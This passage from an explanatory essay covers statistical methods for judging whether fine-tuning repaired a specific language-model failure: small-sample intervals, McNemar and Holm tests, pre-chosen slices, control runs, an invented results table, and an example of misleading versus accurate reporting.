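The interval formula becomes unreliable when there are few items. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of different sizes and found that the usual 95% intervals were too narrow on small tests. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Splitting a large benchmark into slices creates the same problem. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 math problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

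The formula fails when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For comparing two models on a small set of shared items, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test items, tend to be too narrow on small tests. *PaperCritic* used bootstrap intervals on its 100 papers, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than it reports.

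A developer who computes McNemar's test from coin-toss probabilities, as above, does not need the bell curve and can also see when a slice is too small to be worth testing. If five items change and all five are fixes, the p-value is 0.0625, and with six it is 0.031. So if the model makes fewer than six errors on a slice, fine-tuning cannot produce a significant improvement there, even by correcting all of them. In the household-object test described earlier, the model got a net five more images of pink objects right, a gain that could not be significant however many images were fixed and broken.

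The same limit applies when accuracy is already near 100%. A model that scores 98% on a slice of 200 items has only four errors to fix, so a small gain doesn't show that fine-tuning did little. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the developer needs harder items or many more of them.

Testing many slices creates the opposite risk of finding an improvement that isn't there. If a fix has no effect and a developer tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant change. The simplest protection is to name one target slice in advance and base the main conclusion on it. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the important features beforehand where possible and correcting for multiple comparisons.

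One such correction is the Holm method. The developer sorts the p-values from the m slices, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Ibaraki and Chiang applied this correction across their categories of speech error. One of their combinations increased tone errors by 11%, with a p-value of 0.025, but the increase was not significant after the correction. It is still a good reason to collect more data on tone.

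If a developer defines a slice after reading the results, correcting for multiple comparisons can't fully remove the bias. For example, a developer might notice that the fixed items include many questions and then define a slice of "negated questions". That uses the same answers to form the hypothesis and to test it. The developer should describe the pattern as exploratory and test it on new items. Gains on the original failures should be treated the same way, because those scores tend to rise on retraining even without a repair.

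### A table to copy

The next table completes the invented example with two separate test groups of 200 items each and a matched control. The last column compares the targeted model with the control item by item.

| Test items | Number | Before | Fixed | Broken | After | Gain in points (95% interval) | Difference from control in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target slice | 200 | 48.0% | 30 | 18 | 54.0% | +6.0 (−0.7 to +12.7) | +3.0 (−3.8 to +9.8) |
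| New forms of the failure | 200 | 45.0% | 22 | 20 | 46.0% | +1.0 (−5.3 to +7.3) | +0.5 (−5.5 to +6.5) |
| Items that tempt the opposite error | 200 | 90.0% | 5 | 17 | 84.0% | −6.0 (−10.5 to −1.5) | −5.5 (−9.9 to −1.1) |
| Rest of the test set | 4,800 | 81.3% | 320 | 182 | 84.2% | +2.9 (+2.0 to +3.8) | +0.3 (−0.6 to +1.1) |
| Whole test set | 5,000 | 80.0% | 350 | 200 | 83.0% | +3.0 (+2.1 to +3.9) | +0.4 (−0.5 to +1.3) |

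The control gained 2.6 points on the whole test set, so ordinary examples would probably have produced most of the overall improvement. The clearest effect of the targeted examples is that the model now misses more real contradictions that contain a negation. A developer who reported only the bottom row would omit both findings.

A note below the table should give the rule for the target slice, the date the developer set that rule, the number of seeds and what the intervals cover. If the developer used several seeds, the note should also give the range of gains on the target slice. For a classifier, the developer can add confusion matrices from before and after fine-tuning, which would show any shift towards one label. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers language models that screen research for systematic reviews, recommends publishing the complete matrix for every model, dataset and prompt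 so that readers can compute the measures they need.

Developers often summarize such a table in one sentence, and a sentence can mislead even if all its numbers are right:

- **Misleading:** "Fine-tuning on negation errors improved accuracy on negation by 6 points and significantly raised overall accuracy, from 80.0% to 83.0%."
- **Accurate:** "Overall accuracy rose by 3.0 points, about as much as with ordinary examples, but the test did not establish a repair of the negation failure (30 items fixed and 18 broken out of 200), and the model became worse at recognizing real contradictions that contain a negation."

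The misleading sentence puts a significant result next to a nonsignificant one, so readers will probably assume "significantly" applies to both. It also attributes a gain to the targeted examples, even though the control improved nearly as much.

### Objections

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that labeling the features of every test item can be laborious, and they suggest weighing that work against the harm a failure could do. For a rare failure, the work can be prohibitive if the developer relies on natural data. When only 1% of items can show the failure, the developer must search about 75,000 to find 750 that can. Writing or generating the items takes less work, but they may be easier or more uniform than those that users produce.

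Running five seeds each for the targeted model and the control takes ten fine-tuning runs, which may be too expensive for a very large model. A developer who can't afford this should at least publish the fixed and broken counts, since they need no new training or test items. The next priority would be a single control run. Without repeated runs, the developer should say that the result applies to one trained model.

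Publishing the result for every item can conflict with keeping a test secret. The AAIMES Network warns that later models may train on a test once it is public, and recommends withholding part of it. A developer can reduce the conflict by releasing a table that lists each item's number, its slice, and whether each model got it right, while keeping the text of some items private. Others could then check the counts and intervals, though not the labels of the private items.

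A more basic objection is that failure types are hard to count consistently, because people may disagree about whether a wrong answer reflects negation, word overlap or both. About half of the definitions in the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed concern concepts whose meaning researchers dispute. A developer can report how often two people agreed on which items belonged to the slice, then repeat the analysis using only the items on which they agreed. If the gain disappears under this stricter definition, the original claim was too broad. This will not settle how the failure should be defined, but it lets readers see how much the result depends on the definition.

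Overall accuracy is sometimes the right measure. If a company wants a document sorter to make as few mistakes as possible, all mistakes are about equally harmful, and the test has the same mix of documents as the real work, then the model in the example is better, with 30 more correct answers per 1,000. The company should probably use it, even though the control suggests that ordinary examples would have worked about as well. But if missing a real contradiction does far more harm than other errors, the same model could be worse than the original despite its higher overall accuracy, which gives every error equal weight.
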